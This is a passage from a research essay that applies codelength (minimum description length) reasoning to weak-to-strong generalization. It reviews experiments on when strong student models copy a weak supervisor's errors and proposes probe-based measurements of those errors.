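| 12.5% | 80% | 0.090 | 1,320 | 87.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.243 | 2,210 | 100% |
| All examples | 10% | 0.469 | Never | 100% |

In the second row, the student is less accurate than its supervisor because it gets the whole group wrong, including the fifth that the supervisor gets right. In the third row, the student learns where the supervisor is unreliable, which shortens its code, but it still answers every example correctly. Compressible errors are therefore harmful only when the student can identify examples on which the supervisor is more likely to be wrong than right.

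### Evidence from different kinds of error

This calculation should explain several experiments by Burns and colleagues. In one, they trained supervisors as linear probes on only some of the entries in a strong model's representation and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on it. When they instead flipped true labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had learned the systematic errors and ignored the random ones.

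Another experiment made the weak model trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the weak model's answer. Copying that answer then takes very few bits to learn, and the average performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

For each task, Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. One set had mistakes on the longest prompts, another on random examples, and another on the examples that were hardest for a strong model trained on true labels. The gap recovered varied widely between the sets. The strong model and the true labels were the same for every set, so any measure of the true concept's salience before fine-tuning, whether accuracy or codelength, would be the same for all of them. Predicting these results would require a measure that also accounts for the errors.

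The training curves also fit the calculation. When the labels came from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, and so followed a very short rule, the student learned them much faster. When labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This fits the calculation only if larger models need more bits to learn small models' mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier for future models to imitate, because those models learn from text that people wrote.

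### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation assumes that training selects the predictor with the shortest total code, but ordinary training does not aim for this. As *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, standard methods maximise fit to the data, and simplicity is an additional requirement. Marty and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks often behave as if they preferred short codes, but those experiments used networks trained from scratch on artificial data.

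The length of training also matters, not just the number of labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified image network trained on the labels of a linear one. With abundant data, the student reached nearly zero error on the true labels while still disagreeing with some of the weak ones. Further training on the same data, until the student fitted every weak label, raised its error almost to the supervisor's. Repeated passes add no labels, so the total code for each option is unchanged, yet the student moved from one to the other. The calculation is therefore a better guide to a single pass through the data than to long training.

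It also assumes that the student can learn the true concept perfectly, that the supervisor errs equally often on both answers, and that each label is a plain yes or no. Burns and colleagues used the weak model's probabilities as soft labels for their language tasks. A soft label of 0.55 already indicates the supervisor's uncertainty, so the figure of 0.469 bits doesn't apply. Real students can also mix the two options, as Marty and colleagues' networks mixed features, so a gradual shift towards copying is more likely than a sudden switch at 2,130 labels.

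### Existing predictors of weak-to-strong success

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested codelength or V-information as a predictor of weak-to-strong success. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes information-theoretic analysis of weak-to-strong generalization as largely underexplored, and its analysis uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, not codelength.

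Using probes to predict fine-tuning results is an older idea. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used three probe accuracies to predict the scores of 25 language models on six tasks, with errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of predictions from random features. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers searched every combination of three among 84 probe results. They also found that the most accurate type of probe did not always give the best predictions.

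Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) propose the closest existing measure in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They identify the patterns of output that each model can produce from the main directions of its representations, then measure how much the strong model can express that the weak model cannot. According to their theory, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that falls among the patterns only the strong model can express. It may fit other errors during training, but these do not affect its predictions on new examples.

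In one example, the weak model has a noisy version of the label and the strong model has a clean one. The weak model's squared error is 0.4. The student fits the weak outputs almost perfectly on its training data, but its squared error on new examples is only 0.16.

The measure needs no labels. Xue and colleagues tested it on 150 small transformers that predicted properties of molecules and on 52 language models, including 28 that supervised the fine-tuning of Qwen-7B. It correlated strongly with the student's error in every setting, including among smaller supervisors, whose size was a poor predictor. However, each experiment varied only the supervisor and kept the strong model fixed, so the results don't show whether the measure can rank strong models. The measure also doesn't account for which concept the labels express or how many bits each concept takes to learn.

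### Measuring the concept and the errors in bits

The calculation suggests measuring the codelength of the true labels and the codelength of the supervisor's errors, both before and after fine-tuning:

1. Set aside examples with true labels that the student will not train on, and label them with the supervisor as well.
2. Save the strong model's representations of these examples before and after fine-tuning on weak labels, at the same layers.
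3. Compute the prequential codelength of the true labels on each set of representations.
4. Compute the prequential codelength of the errors on each set, using one probe for examples whose true answer is "yes" and another for those whose true answer is "no".

Step 4 needs two probes, one for each true answer, because an error is the exclusive-or of the true label and the supervisor's label, and a linear probe may be unable to extract an exclusive-or. Among examples with the same true answer, the supervisor's label alone determines whether there is an error, so each probe no longer has to extract the exclusive-or.

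The right baseline for the errors is the frequency code. For a 90% accurate supervisor, it takes 469 bits per 1,000 examples, while a uniform code takes 1,000 and would make even random errors seem to compress by about a factor of two. If the measured codelength is shorter than the baseline, the student could save bits by learning about the errors. The researcher should also count the examples on which the probe rates an error as more likely than not, because only those would lower the student's accuracy.

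The measurements taken before fine-tuning should serve as the prediction, because those predicted reliance in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. The measurements taken afterwards help explain what happened. If fine-tuning shortens the code for the true labels and leaves the code for the errors at its baseline length, it has made the right concept easier to learn. A shorter code for the errors means the student has begun to represent them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows in theory that too much training on the teacher's labels can make a student forget a difficult skill it had from pretraining, which would appear as a longer code for the true labels.

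After fine-tuning, the true labels would be easy to predict even from a student that had only learned to copy its supervisor, because the copied labels would agree with the true ones 90% of the time. A probe that used these copied labels would need about 0.469 bits per true label. The code for the true labels must therefore be shorter than 469 bits per 1,000 examples to show that the student has learned more than imitation.

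The sets of labels with equal error rates would make a good first test. A researcher could compute the codelength of each set's errors on the pretrained model and check whether the gap recovered is smaller when the errors compress better. Random flips should not compress at all, and writing the weak answer into the prompt should bring the codelength of the errors close to zero. If the measure failed on these cases, there would be little reason to try it on the errors of real supervisors.

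A linear probe may also be a poor substitute for fine-tuning, and Lovering and colleagues computed their codelengths by training the whole network. But Burns and colleagues found similar trends on some of their language tasks with linear probes in place of fine-tuning, which is a reason to start with probes. Either way, the measurement needs true labels, so it could be used to study weak supervision only on tasks that people can already check.
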